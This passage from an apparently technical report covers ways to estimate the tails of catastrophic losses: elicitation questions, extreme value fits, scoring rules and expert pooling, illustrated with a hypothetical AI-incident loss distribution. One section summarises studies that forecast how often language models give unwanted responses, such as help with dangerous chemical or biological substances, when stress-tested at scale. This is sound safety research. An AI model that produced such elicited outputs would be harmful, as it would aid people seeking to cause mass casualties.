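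The second answer can also be higher than the first. Suppose an expert says 2% and then 20%, reasoning that most incidents stay contained but that one that has passed $100 billion is probably out of anyone's control. No single α fits both answers, so the analyst can use a separate α for each tenfold range. The chance that an incident causes more than $1 trillion of damage is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 if the first answer is applied twice. If the 20% also holds for each further tenfold step up to the $100 trillion ceiling, the expected loss is $5.0 billion instead of $2.8 billion.

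An expert who accepts a power law can still give rising answers if they are unsure of α. Someone who thinks α is equally likely to be 1 or 2 should answer 5.5% at the first step, the average of 10% and 1%. At the second step they should answer 9.2%, because an incident that has already passed $100 billion makes the heavier tail more probable. To distinguish this uncertainty from a rejection of power laws, the analyst can ask how many of 1,000 incidents above $10 billion would pass $100 billion, and how sure the expert is of that number.

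Equal answers are weaker evidence than they look, because people may repeat a number when they have no better idea. An offshore engineer whom Colman interviewed about extreme waves gave the same distribution for the 100-year and the 1,000-year step. Different answers are more informative about an expert's tail than identical ones if the expert has a reason for them.

Even two steps leave some of the tail unjudged. With an α of 1.5, losses above $1 trillion account for only 10% of the tail's contribution to the expected loss, so the two answers cover most of that contribution, but with an α of 1.1 those losses account for 63%.

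### Whether experts can answer it

No published trial appears to have tested the conditional question on losses with a known tail, so the case for it depends on its logic and on evidence about similar questions. The question also can't correct a 95th percentile that the expert has set too low, and the expected loss will then be too low even if r is accurate.

Naming $100 billion could anchor the expert by suggesting that such losses are realistic. Bousquet argues instead that a threshold supplied by the analyst ties the expert to the physical phenomenon and reduces bias. An analyst can check by also asking what amount only one in ten of the incidents above $10 billion would exceed. Under a power law, an answer of $46 billion implies an α of 1.5, and $81 billion implies 1.1. If an expert's two answers imply very different values of α, the question format is probably influencing at least one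 of them. Giving different experts different thresholds would also show how much the named figure affects the answers.

A more basic objection is that experts may have no settled belief about such extreme losses, in which case they construct an answer when asked. Colman's wave expert, the eminent offshore engineer Rod Rainey, is a good example. Rainey twice estimated the 10-year significant wave height (a standard measure of how rough the sea is) at a buoy in the Gulf of Alaska. Rainey had no special knowledge of the location and reasoned from the coast of Donegal. The table gives the answers in metres. The tertiles divide the possible values into three equally likely ranges.

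| Session | Minimum | Lower tertile | Upper tertile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| January 2024 | 13 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 19 |

Rainey put two-thirds of the probability above 17 metres in the first session, but two-thirds below 16.5 metres in the second. Colman combined the second set of answers with the buoy's record and got an estimate of 13.4 metres, close to the minimum Rainey had given both times. This estimate was for the 10-year level, which is not far into the tail. Rainey answered the question about that level quickly in the first session, but needed a long discussion before answering about the step to the 100-year level.

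Results from one expert and one buoy can't show how unstable such judgements are in general. The two sessions also used slightly different questions, and in the second Rainey had to revise the tertiles because the first pair was inconsistent with the other answers. Still, an analyst should expect r to change if the same expert answers again a year later, and asking twice to measure the change takes little effort.

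An advantage of the conditional question is that the expert only has to judge how often an already very bad incident becomes ten times worse, rather than picture a $100 billion incident from nothing. That depends on factors the expert may know about, such as how many organisations run the same system and how quickly they could switch it off. Even a range for r as wide as 1% to 20% is usable, because with the $100 trillion ceiling it puts the expected loss between $2.6 billion and $27 billion.

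## What data can reveal about a tail, and whether tail forecasts can be tested

If an expert answers the conditional question with a range of 1% to 20%, α could be anywhere from 2 to 0.7. A record of past losses, where one exists, can narrow that range. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations in a sample, provides methods for estimating α from such a record and extrapolating to losses larger than any it contains.

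### From a threshold to an extrapolation

The analyst picks a threshold u, keeps only the n losses above it, and fits the generalised Pareto distribution to them:

P(L > x | L > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and a positive ξ again means a power law with α = 1/ξ. Multiplying this curve by the share of all losses that exceed u gives an exceedance probability for any x, including values far larger than any in the record.

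If the tail is an exact power law above u, α can be estimated with the Hill estimator, α = n / Σ ln(x/u), where the sum runs over the n losses above u. Suppose u is $10 billion and five AI incidents had exceeded it, with losses of $12, $15, $20, $40 and $100 billion. The logarithms add up to 4.97, so α is about 1.0. If the largest loss had been $1 trillion, α would be about 0.7, and if it had been $50 billion, about 1.2. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, so changing a single loss can change whether the estimated mean is finite.

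More data improves the estimate of ξ only slowly, because its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n. In the AI example, a record of 1,000 incidents would contain about 50 above $10 billion. If the true α were 1.5, a typical 95% interval from those 50 losses would run from about 0.9 to 5. With the $100 trillion ceiling, that interval corresponds to an expected loss between $2.2 billion and $10 billion.

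The method also assumes that losses are independent and come from a single distribution, that the future will resemble the past, and that the threshold is high enough for the generalised Pareto to be a good approximation. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that may follow a different pattern, but raising it leaves fewer losses to fit. Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimates are stable. Bousquet and Keller note that with short records the interval for ξ often includes both negative and positive values, in which case the data can't show whether losses have a maximum.

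### Epidemics, wars and cyber losses

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Unlike a death toll, which can't exceed the population, intensity has no fixed upper limit, so they didn't have to choose a ceiling.

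Their threshold was 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or about 8,000 deaths a year at today's world population, and 151 epidemics exceeded it. The fit gave a ξ of 1.40, so α is about 0.71. The estimates barely changed when they moved the threshold across a fortyfold range. To turn the fitted curve into recurrence times, they combined it with the number of epidemics recorded each year from 2000 to 2019.

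| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Average time between such events | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, as recorded by mid-2021 | 0.33 | 59 years | 55–64 |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 182–244 |
| Influenza of 1918–20 | 5.7 | 400 years | 332–489 |

These intervals are too narrow. Marani and colleagues obtained them by randomly changing each historical figure by up to 50%, which allows for errors in old records but not for chance in which epidemics occurred. The usual formula for that sampling error, applied to 151 epidemics, gives a range of roughly 150 to 1,100 years for the average time between epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza. The frequency of epidemics has also varied ninefold since 1600. Marani and colleagues estimate that when the 1918 influenza struck, an epidemic that intense could be expected every 91 years on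 average.

In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated an average of under 12,000 years between such pandemics. A pandemic of that size would be almost 90 times as intense as the worst one in their data, and there are no observations to test whether the power law continues that far.

Other analyses show how strongly the estimated chance of an extreme death toll depends on the choice of curve. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) fits a power law with an α of 0.34 to the death tolls of 43 epidemics that each killed more than about 33,000 people, and a lognormal to a larger set of 72. Under the power law, 2.9% of epidemics that pass 33,000 deaths go on to pass a billion, compared with 0.4% under the lognormal. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) concludes that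 the same 72 epidemics are compatible with a power law but that thinner-tailed distributions could explain them equally well.

Estimates for wars are also low. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, put α at about 0.53, give or take 0.07, for wars between 1823 and 2003. Even these 180 years of data can't show whether the pattern of wars has changed since 1945. Clauset calculated that the absence of very large wars since then would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

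This problem is worse for the cyber estimates of α that Chen and Wang list, 0.6 to 0.7, because software and attackers change within a few years. Independence is also doubtful, since one piece of malware can hit thousands of firms on the same day. Even if every assumption held, an analyst who estimated α at 0.65 would need about 85 losses above the threshold to rule out a value of 1.

### Shaking that the rock can't produce

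Analysts extrapolated much further for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the designated site of a repository for US nuclear waste. They wanted to estimate the ground motion that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring during the repository's 10,000-year lifetime, or 1 in 100 million per year. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme ground motions and Yucca Mountain*, recount that they first noticed extreme motions when analysts extended the site's 1998 hazard analysis to that level. These results led to a workshop in 2004 and years of further research.

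Such an analysis combines the frequency of earthquakes with the strength of the shaking each one might cause, and usually treats the scatter in that strength as lognormal, with no upper limit. Suppose a large earthquake strikes near the site once every 10,000 years. Shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million is then shaking that only one in 10,000 such earthquakes would exceed, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale. At that level, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed lognormal curve.

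Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, calculated how hard the ground could shake, given the stress that rock can hold and the speed at which a fault can rupture. Their limit for horizontal velocity was 3.6 metres per second. The hazard analysis gave higher horizontal velocities at yearly probabilities below about one in a million, so that part of its curve was physically impossible by their calculation. Their vertical limit of 5.7 metres per second did not conflict with the analysis, even at a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million.

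Seismologists could find this error because they had a physical limit that didn't depend on the earthquake record. No one has a comparable calculation for the damage an AI system could do. An analyst who extrapolates AI losses to very small probabilities could therefore make the same mistake without noticing, or the opposite one by choosing a tail that is too thin.

### Extrapolating the behaviour of language models

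AI developers have plenty of data on one kind of rare event, a model's unwanted response to a prompt. They can test thousands of prompts before release, but users may then send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the tested prompts to the much larger number sent after release.

Jones and colleagues start from a prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model almost always refuses has some small p, so a developer can learn from a test in which nothing went wrong. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line to those scores against the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to rarer scores. The line implies that, for the highest p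 expected among a given number of prompts, ln(1/p) shrinks by the same factor each time that number grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then ln(1/p) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks to two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, p is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

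Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, while a lognormal fitted to all the scores did so 72% of the time. This is good evidence that extrapolating from the top of a sample works better than extrapolating from the whole sample. But the largest deployments they simulated were only 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the deployment prompts.

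If deployment brings a new kind of prompt, the forecast can fail badly. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a type that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. They also used the method to forecast the highest probability, across toxic prompts from real users, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

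Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast error, and train the model to reduce it. They block any change that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a risk score. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut the error about threefold. The approach is promising for failures that developers can already produce in the laboratory, but it offers less for kinds of input that nobody has thought to collect, because the simulated deployments won't contain them.

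Even a perfect forecast of this sort would leave α in the AI example unknown, because it predicts how often a model produces a bad output, not how much harm follows. An answer that a chemist could have found in a library and an answer that helps someone start an epidemic each count as one bad output. If bad outputs became ten times as common, and each was as likely as before to cause a serious incident, there would be ten times as many serious incidents. But 5% of them would still exceed $10 billion, and the shape of the tail beyond that point would not change. The amount of damage depends mostly on other things, such as what the user can do with the answer, how many copies of the model make the same mistake at once, and how soon anyone notices.

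### Too few chances to be wrong

When no record exists and the tail comes from experts, an analyst can test the experts with calibration questions, but 14 questions reveal little about how well they judge extremes. A perfectly calibrated expert can expect an average of 0.7 true values above the 95th percentiles and 0.014 above the 99.9th. If another expert's stated 99.9th percentiles are really 99th percentiles, true values are ten times as likely to exceed them as that expert thinks. Yet that expert still has an 87% chance of seeing no true value above those limits, compared with 98.6% for the perfectly calibrated expert.

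Cooke mentions a rule of thumb that each bin in a test like this should have at least five expected observations, which analysts often relax to one. A test with a bin above the 99.9th percentile would therefore need 5,000 questions, or 1,000 under the relaxed rule.

A long run without a disaster is also weak evidence that disasters are very rare. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without the event rule out only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. A model that passes 1,000 test prompts could still fail on 0.3% of prompts in use, which would be 30 million failures in ten billion uses.

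In the AI example, damage exceeds $100 billion in 0.05% of incidents under the lognormal and in 1% under the power law with α = 0.7. A record of 100 incidents with no such loss rules out only rates above 3%, so it is consistent with both models. Ruling out the power law would require about 300 incidents without such a loss, and the distribution of losses would have to stay the same throughout.

### Why good scores can go to bad tails

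Forecasting tournaments rank people with proper scoring rules, which penalise each forecast based on the outcome in such a way that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. One example is the logarithmic score, −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome y. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts with different tail indices.

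The proof relies on mixing two distributions. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports

(1 − λ)G + λF,

where λ is small. Far enough out, F's tail dominates however small λ is, so the mixture has the tail index of F. But as λ shrinks, the mixture's expected penalty approaches that of the true distribution. With the logarithmic score, the difference is never more than −ln(1 − λ), or about 0.001 when λ is 1 in 1,000. If G is the lognormal in the AI example and F has the power-law tail with α = 0.7, that mixture has an infinite mean, while the lognormal's mean is $2.7 billion. Their expected scores are almost the same.

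The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the tail index describes what happens as losses grow without limit. With the $100 trillion ceiling, the same mixture raises the expected loss by only $24 million. Brehmer and Strokorb acknowledge that analysts are often more interested in a high quantile, or in the average loss beyond it, than in the index. Proper scores exist for the quantile alone, and for the quantile and that average together. But these scores can vary so much between outcomes that a realistic number of forecasts may be too few to compare two forecasters.

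The theorem still applies when a score gives extra weight to large outcomes, or when several scores are used together. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid it by dividing each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest and scoring the forecast's tail against those ratios. As the sample grows and the losses used lie further into the tail, the distribution of the ratios comes to depend only on α. With the logarithmic score, the best-scoring α is the Hill estimate. The method is a sound way to rank models of car insurance claims, where data is plentiful, but it needs a large sample of losses from one distribution.

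Common scores can also penalize forecasters surprisingly little when an outcome they ruled out occurs. Cooke gives an example with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole cumulative curve with the outcome. The true quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The first expert gives zero probability to 30% of the actual outcomes and the second to 60%, yet both have the same expected score.

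### Judging forecasters after a disaster

People often wait until a disaster has happened to ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters this way rewards the wrong ones. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The best forecaster knows the predictable part, a second forecaster always predicts the long-run average, and an "extremist" takes the best forecast and adds 2.5.

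| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best when only the largest outcomes are counted. Honest forecasts look too low in those cases because extreme outcomes are usually due partly to bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe therefore gain by exaggerating its probability.

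The same error can occur in AI forecasting. Ranking forecasters only on benchmarks that AI systems passed unexpectedly early favours those who always predict rapid progress. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the questions in advance and scoring all of them, or by grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave rather than by outcome.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show how to focus on extremes without this bias. They check whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts implied, and whether the sizes of those outcomes are spread as the forecasts implied. For example, a tenth of the outcomes above the threshold should fall in the top tenth of the tail forecast for them. Both checks matter because a forecaster who doubles every correct tail probability gets the spread right but the frequency wrong.

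They applied the checks to 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical corrections of the raw forecasts had almost the same average score. The one based on a logistic curve scored about 1% better, but its tail was far too light. The other, based on a distribution from extreme value theory, did not pass every test, but it did much better in the tail, which made it the better choice for someone worried about floods despite its slightly worse average score.

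Researchers have since started using tail calibration to build forecasting models as well as to judge them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a training penalty for miscalibrated tails, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the checks to forecasts of extreme heat. Weather suits this approach because there are new outcomes every day. The highest threshold in the rainfall study, 15 millimetres, was only about the 99.5th percentile, and roughly 400 observations exceeded it.

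### Questions that never pay out

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, because no one would be left to collect the reward. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore give extinction a probability of zero. Researchers have instead tried asking about nearer events and scoring forecasters against one another.

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict the median answer of another skilled group and earn more the closer they get. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed it in 2021 for questions with no checkable answer. They reasoned that if the other group is competent and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. On questions with checkable answers, they found that people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

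That result may not carry over to extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', so a forecaster's best answer would depend on which group the organisers chose as the benchmark. Someone who believed the risk was 3% but expected the other group to say 0.4% would earn more by answering 0.4%. Two groups that predict each other can also settle on a well-known number, such as the 5% that appeared repeatedly in the tournament's background material, even if it is wrong. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a question, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are correct.

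A nearer-term proxy at least has a real outcome. For extinction E and a proxy event X,

P(E) = P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X),

and the outcome of X tests only P(X). The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later exchange, for example, saw a 1% chance that evaluators would find, by 2030, the dangerous abilities that would raise their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That path contributes 1% × 1% = 0.01%, a tenth of their total. If 2030 arrives without such a finding, their forecast of the proxy will look good, but nine-tenths of their risk estimate will be untested. The finding itself would be much stronger evidence, though still not a test of the 1%.

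Proxies are more useful for the size of losses, because smaller incidents are common enough to count. Each year, forecasters could predict what share of AI incidents above $10 million will pass $100 million. If 10% of 300 such incidents did, the 95% interval for the share would be about 7% to 13%, which puts α between 0.9 and 1.2 at that scale. Applying that estimate to incidents above $10 billion requires assuming that α stays the same across a thousandfold increase in size.

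## Combining experts and representing a tail of unknown shape

Experts' past scores rarely show which of them is right about extreme losses, so an analyst usually has to combine a panel's widely differing answers. The pooling formula, which turns these answers into a single probability or distribution, can affect the result more than most of the individual experts do.

### Ten experts and three averages

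Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean of the ten probabilities is about 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is about 1 in 400,000, and the median is 1 in a million. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $1 billion using the arithmetic mean, $2.5 million using the geometric mean and $1 million using the median. The table shows how each average changes when some of the experts change their answers.

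| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1 in a million, one says 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in a million |
| The nine say 1 in a billion instead | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in a billion |
| The one says 1 in 10 instead | 1 in 100 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in a million |
| Six say 1 in a million, four say 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in a million |

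The justification for the arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is that it gives the probability of the catastrophe if exactly one of the ten experts is right and the analyst has no idea which. But one careless expert can determine the result. Random slips also push the mean upwards, because someone who means 1 in a million can err upwards by a lot but downwards by at most one millionth.

The geometric mean is the basis of the logarithmic pool, which also rescales the results so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets this as averaging the experts' evidence, since the method averages their log odds. An expert who says 1 in a million may know something that rules out most routes to disaster, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers it an advantage that such low probabilities strongly influence the result. But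 a very low number can also come from overconfidence, and the formula gives it the same influence either way. If a single expert says zero, the pool is zero whatever the others say. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and treats it as an advantage because it lets every member of a group block outcomes they detest, but it's a serious defect when a panel is estimating a risk.

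*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each method also has an inconsistency. The logarithmic pool's result depends on how the analyst divides up the event. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe from an engineered virus and 0.01% from a cyberattack, while another gives the reverse. Both put the total at 1.01%, but pooling each cause separately gives about 0.1% for each, or 0.2% in total, which is about a fifth of the figure they agree on.

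With a linear pool, the result depends on whether new evidence is taken into account before or after averaging. Suppose the ten experts learn of a warning sign that they all consider 1,000 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The pooled probability is 9% if each expert updates before the analyst averages, but 50% if the analyst averages first and then updates. The discrepancy disappears if the analyst, when averaging the updated probabilities, also gives more weight to the experts who thought the warning sign more likely, which here means the dissenter. No formula avoids both inconsistencies, though some statisticians consider these tests misguided because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief.

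The median is the hardest to distort, but it ignores up to four dissenters out of ten, even if they are the only ones who have studied the problem.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real data, citing a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues. That study used 69 questions about geopolitics, whereas ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 questions without a single event. Its result is therefore weak evidence about which average is better for catastrophes. The same caution applies to extremising, which means pushing a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* justifies it partly by arguing that each forecaster allows for their own ignorance but not for what the others know. Multiplying the log odds of the geometric mean here by 1.5 would lower the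 estimated risk from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 250 million, with no new evidence about the catastrophe.

The best way to combine estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If they have similar information and differ because of noise, the geometric mean or the median is reasonable. If they have incompatible views of how the world works, and one of those views must be roughly right, the arithmetic mean is better. Disagreements about catastrophes are often of the second kind. But the analyst should examine an expert's reasons before relying on an average dominated by that expert's estimate.

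### Averaging distributions or percentiles

Experts estimating the size of a loss each give a whole distribution. An analyst can average these distributions either by averaging the experts' probabilities of exceeding each loss or by averaging the losses they give at each percentile. Suppose we add a second expert to the AI example, with a median of $100 billion and a 95th percentile of $1 trillion, and both experts' beliefs are lognormal.

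| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Expected loss | Chance of more than $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | $0.1bn | $1bn | $10bn | $2.7bn | 1 in 40 billion |
| Second expert | $10bn | $100bn | $1,000bn | $266bn | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average of distributions | $0.17bn | $10bn | $600bn | $135bn | 1 in 4,000 |
| Average of percentiles | $5bn | $50bn | $505bn | $135bn | 1 in 13,000 |
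| Average of percentiles, log scale | $1bn | $10bn | $100bn | $27bn | 1 in 2.5 million |

On the dollar scale, both methods give the same expected loss, because averaging every percentile also averages the means. But averaging percentiles makes the largest losses less likely. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale produces a range that is proportionally no wider than either expert's, even though the experts' medians differ by a factor of 100.

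*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that averaging experts' distributions gives a variance equal to the experts' average variance plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the result. Averaging their percentiles instead gives a variance no greater than the experts' average variance, however much they disagree.

Cooke compared two ways of combining experts' judgments in 49 studies with calibration questions. Averages of percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted averages of distributions failed in two. But averaging percentiles is reasonable for interpolation. If experts have judged how widely a pollutant spreads 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, averaging the percentiles for those two distances gives a sensible distribution for 15 kilometres.

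Cooke also compares errors in the central forecast, measured as a multiple of the true value. The mean error was 1,472 when analysts averaged the experts' medians, but 3.8 when they took the median of an equally weighted average of distributions. A few very large errors account for most of that difference. The geometric means of the same errors were 0.63 and 0.43, so averaging distributions was usually better, but by a much smaller margin.

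### How heavy-tailed experts' errors are

Statisticians often assume that experts' errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large errors rare. Lobo and Yao (2025), in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, tested this assumption on 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, and found clear evidence of fatter tails. They fitted a family of curves in which a shape parameter of 2 gives the normal distribution and 1 gives the double exponential, which falls exponentially on both sides of its centre. Most of the fitted shape parameters were between 0.9 and 1.6. With a double exponential, an error of more than four standard deviations happens about once in 290 judgements, compared with once in 16,000 with a normal distribution.

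The running average of Cooke's 10,189 percentage errors did not settle, and the errors behave as if their mean were infinite. Their tails are much heavier than those of the curves in Lobo and Yao's range, which all have finite means. A double exponential doesn't even have a heavy tail by the definition used for losses.

The two measures also differ. Lobo and Yao examined how often a judgement was far from the consensus, while Cooke divided each expert's error by the true value, which produces huge percentages when that value is close to zero. But the running average of the panels' errors kept growing even when Cooke removed the questions with true values below 0.1.

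Both results could be true of the same experts. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and truth follows a double exponential distribution with scale b. The chance that the ratio exceeds a large number R is then ½R^(−1/b), a power law with α = 1/b. If b is 1 or more, the average ratio is infinite, even though the errors look moderate on a logarithmic scale. Neither study shows that experts' errors follow this distribution, so this is only a possible reconciliation.

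Cooke (2026) concludes in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts shouldn't average point forecasts, since adding experts makes the average worse. When the experts give distributions, adding more experts improves the panel's statistical accuracy. Lobo and Yao instead propose a compromise between the mean and the median, which makes sense if tails are only moderately fat.

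Heavy-tailed errors also change how an analyst should interpret disagreement. If two experts' errors are normal and equally large, the most likely value is halfway between their forecasts. Bordley, commenting on Cooke's paper, notes that combining forecasts with Cauchy errors can produce several peaks. When two forecasts are far apart, the combined curve has a peak near each, because one expert is more likely to be badly wrong than both are to be moderately wrong. A single "best estimate" between them would then be a value that neither expert expects and that is unlikely under the combined curve.

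For the panel of ten, this is a reason to suspect the dissenter, but the other nine could share a mistake. Across 40 panels, Cooke found that where the truth fell in one expert's distribution had an average correlation of 0.39 with where it fell in another's. With that correlation, the average of nine experts' errors would be about as variable as the average of two independent ones, so nine experts who have read the same papers should get less than nine times the weight of one dissenter.

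### How the Classical Model weights experts and ends the tail

The Classical Model pools by averaging distributions, and Cooke gives the formula for its weights. An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information,

and is zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. Information measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background. Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.01, information scores of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the cut-off is 0.05. The products for the first two are 0.55 and 0.15, so they get 79% and 21% of the weight, and the third expert gets none. Accuracy usually decides the matter, because information typically varies by less than a factor of three within a panel. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the pool the best score, which usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

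The weighted pool was more statistically accurate than an equally weighted one in 45 of 58 studies, and more informative in 56. These comparisons favour the weighted pool because they use the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. But the weighted pool also did better in tests that used separate questions for each step, by a margin that chance is very unlikely to explain. Performance weighting therefore works well for the part of the distribution that calibration questions can test. It is riskier for the tail, because it can remove the only expert who expects very large losses on the basis of ten or so questions that show nothing about that expert's 99.9th percentile.

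The analyst also sets the tail by choosing the overshoot k, which fixes where every distribution ends. Cooke explains that k must be very large to make much difference to the weights, but it can make a big difference to the expected loss. If the AI example uses only the first expert and keeps the lognormal curve below the 95th percentile, the expected loss is $2.1 billion when k is 10%, $4.6 billion when k is 1,000% and $27 billion when k is 10,000%.

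An expert with no weight can also affect the tail, because the range covers every expert's answers. Suppose the second expert, whose 95th percentile is $1 trillion, fails the accuracy test and gets zero weight. With k at 10%, the distributions end at $1.1 trillion instead of $11 billion. The expected loss rises from $2.1 billion to $29 billion, or to $24 billion on a logarithmic scale, even though the first expert's answers haven't changed. Analysts who use the Classical Model for catastrophic losses should replace the tail it produces with an explicit tail model.

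### A mixture of tails

An analyst who doesn't know α can use several values and give each a weight. The exceedance probability is then

P(L > x) = p × Σ wᵢ(q/x)^αᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on αᵢ and the weights add up to 1. A linear pool of experts with different tails is a mixture of this sort. Suppose all ten experts agree on a 5% chance of damage above $10 billion, but nine believe that α is 2 beyond that point and one believes it is 0.7. A logarithmic pool of the same tails is a single power law whose α is the average, 1.87. The last column of the table assumes that it also keeps 5% of the probability above $10 billion.

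| Damage above | Chance, linear pool | Share of that chance from the dissenter | Chance, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 690 | 69% | 1 in 1,500 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 4,900 | 98% | 1 in 110,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 25,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 8 million |

The dissenter has a tenth of the weight but accounts for almost all the chance of damage above $1 trillion. As in Brehmer and Strokorb's proof, the heaviest tail dominates the combined distribution far enough out, however little weight it has. Taleb (2012) concludes in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* that if a variable might follow a power law, then it does, with the lowest possible exponent.

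The heaviest tail in a mixture eventually dominates however small its weight, but the weight still matters because real losses have a ceiling. If the weight on α = 0.7 is 1 in 1,000 and the rest is on α = 2, the heavier component dominates above about $2 trillion. If its weight is one in a million, it dominates only above about $400 trillion, which is beyond the $100 trillion ceiling, and it adds almost nothing to the expected loss. With that ceiling, each percentage point of weight moved from α = 2 to α = 0.7 adds about $240 million to the expected loss. The panel's 10% weight on α = 0.7 gives a total expected loss of $5.0 billion, compared with $2.7 billion for the logarithmic pool.

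Uncertainty about α also raises the expected loss, even when the average α stays the same. Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, derives this from the curvature of α/(α − 1), the ratio of the average loss beyond a threshold to the threshold. The ratio is 3 when α is 1.5, but it averages 4.1 when α is equally likely to be 1.2 (a ratio of 6) or 1.8 (a ratio of 2.25). An analyst who uses only the best estimate of α will therefore understate the expected loss, even if that estimate is unbiased.

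### Bounds instead of weights

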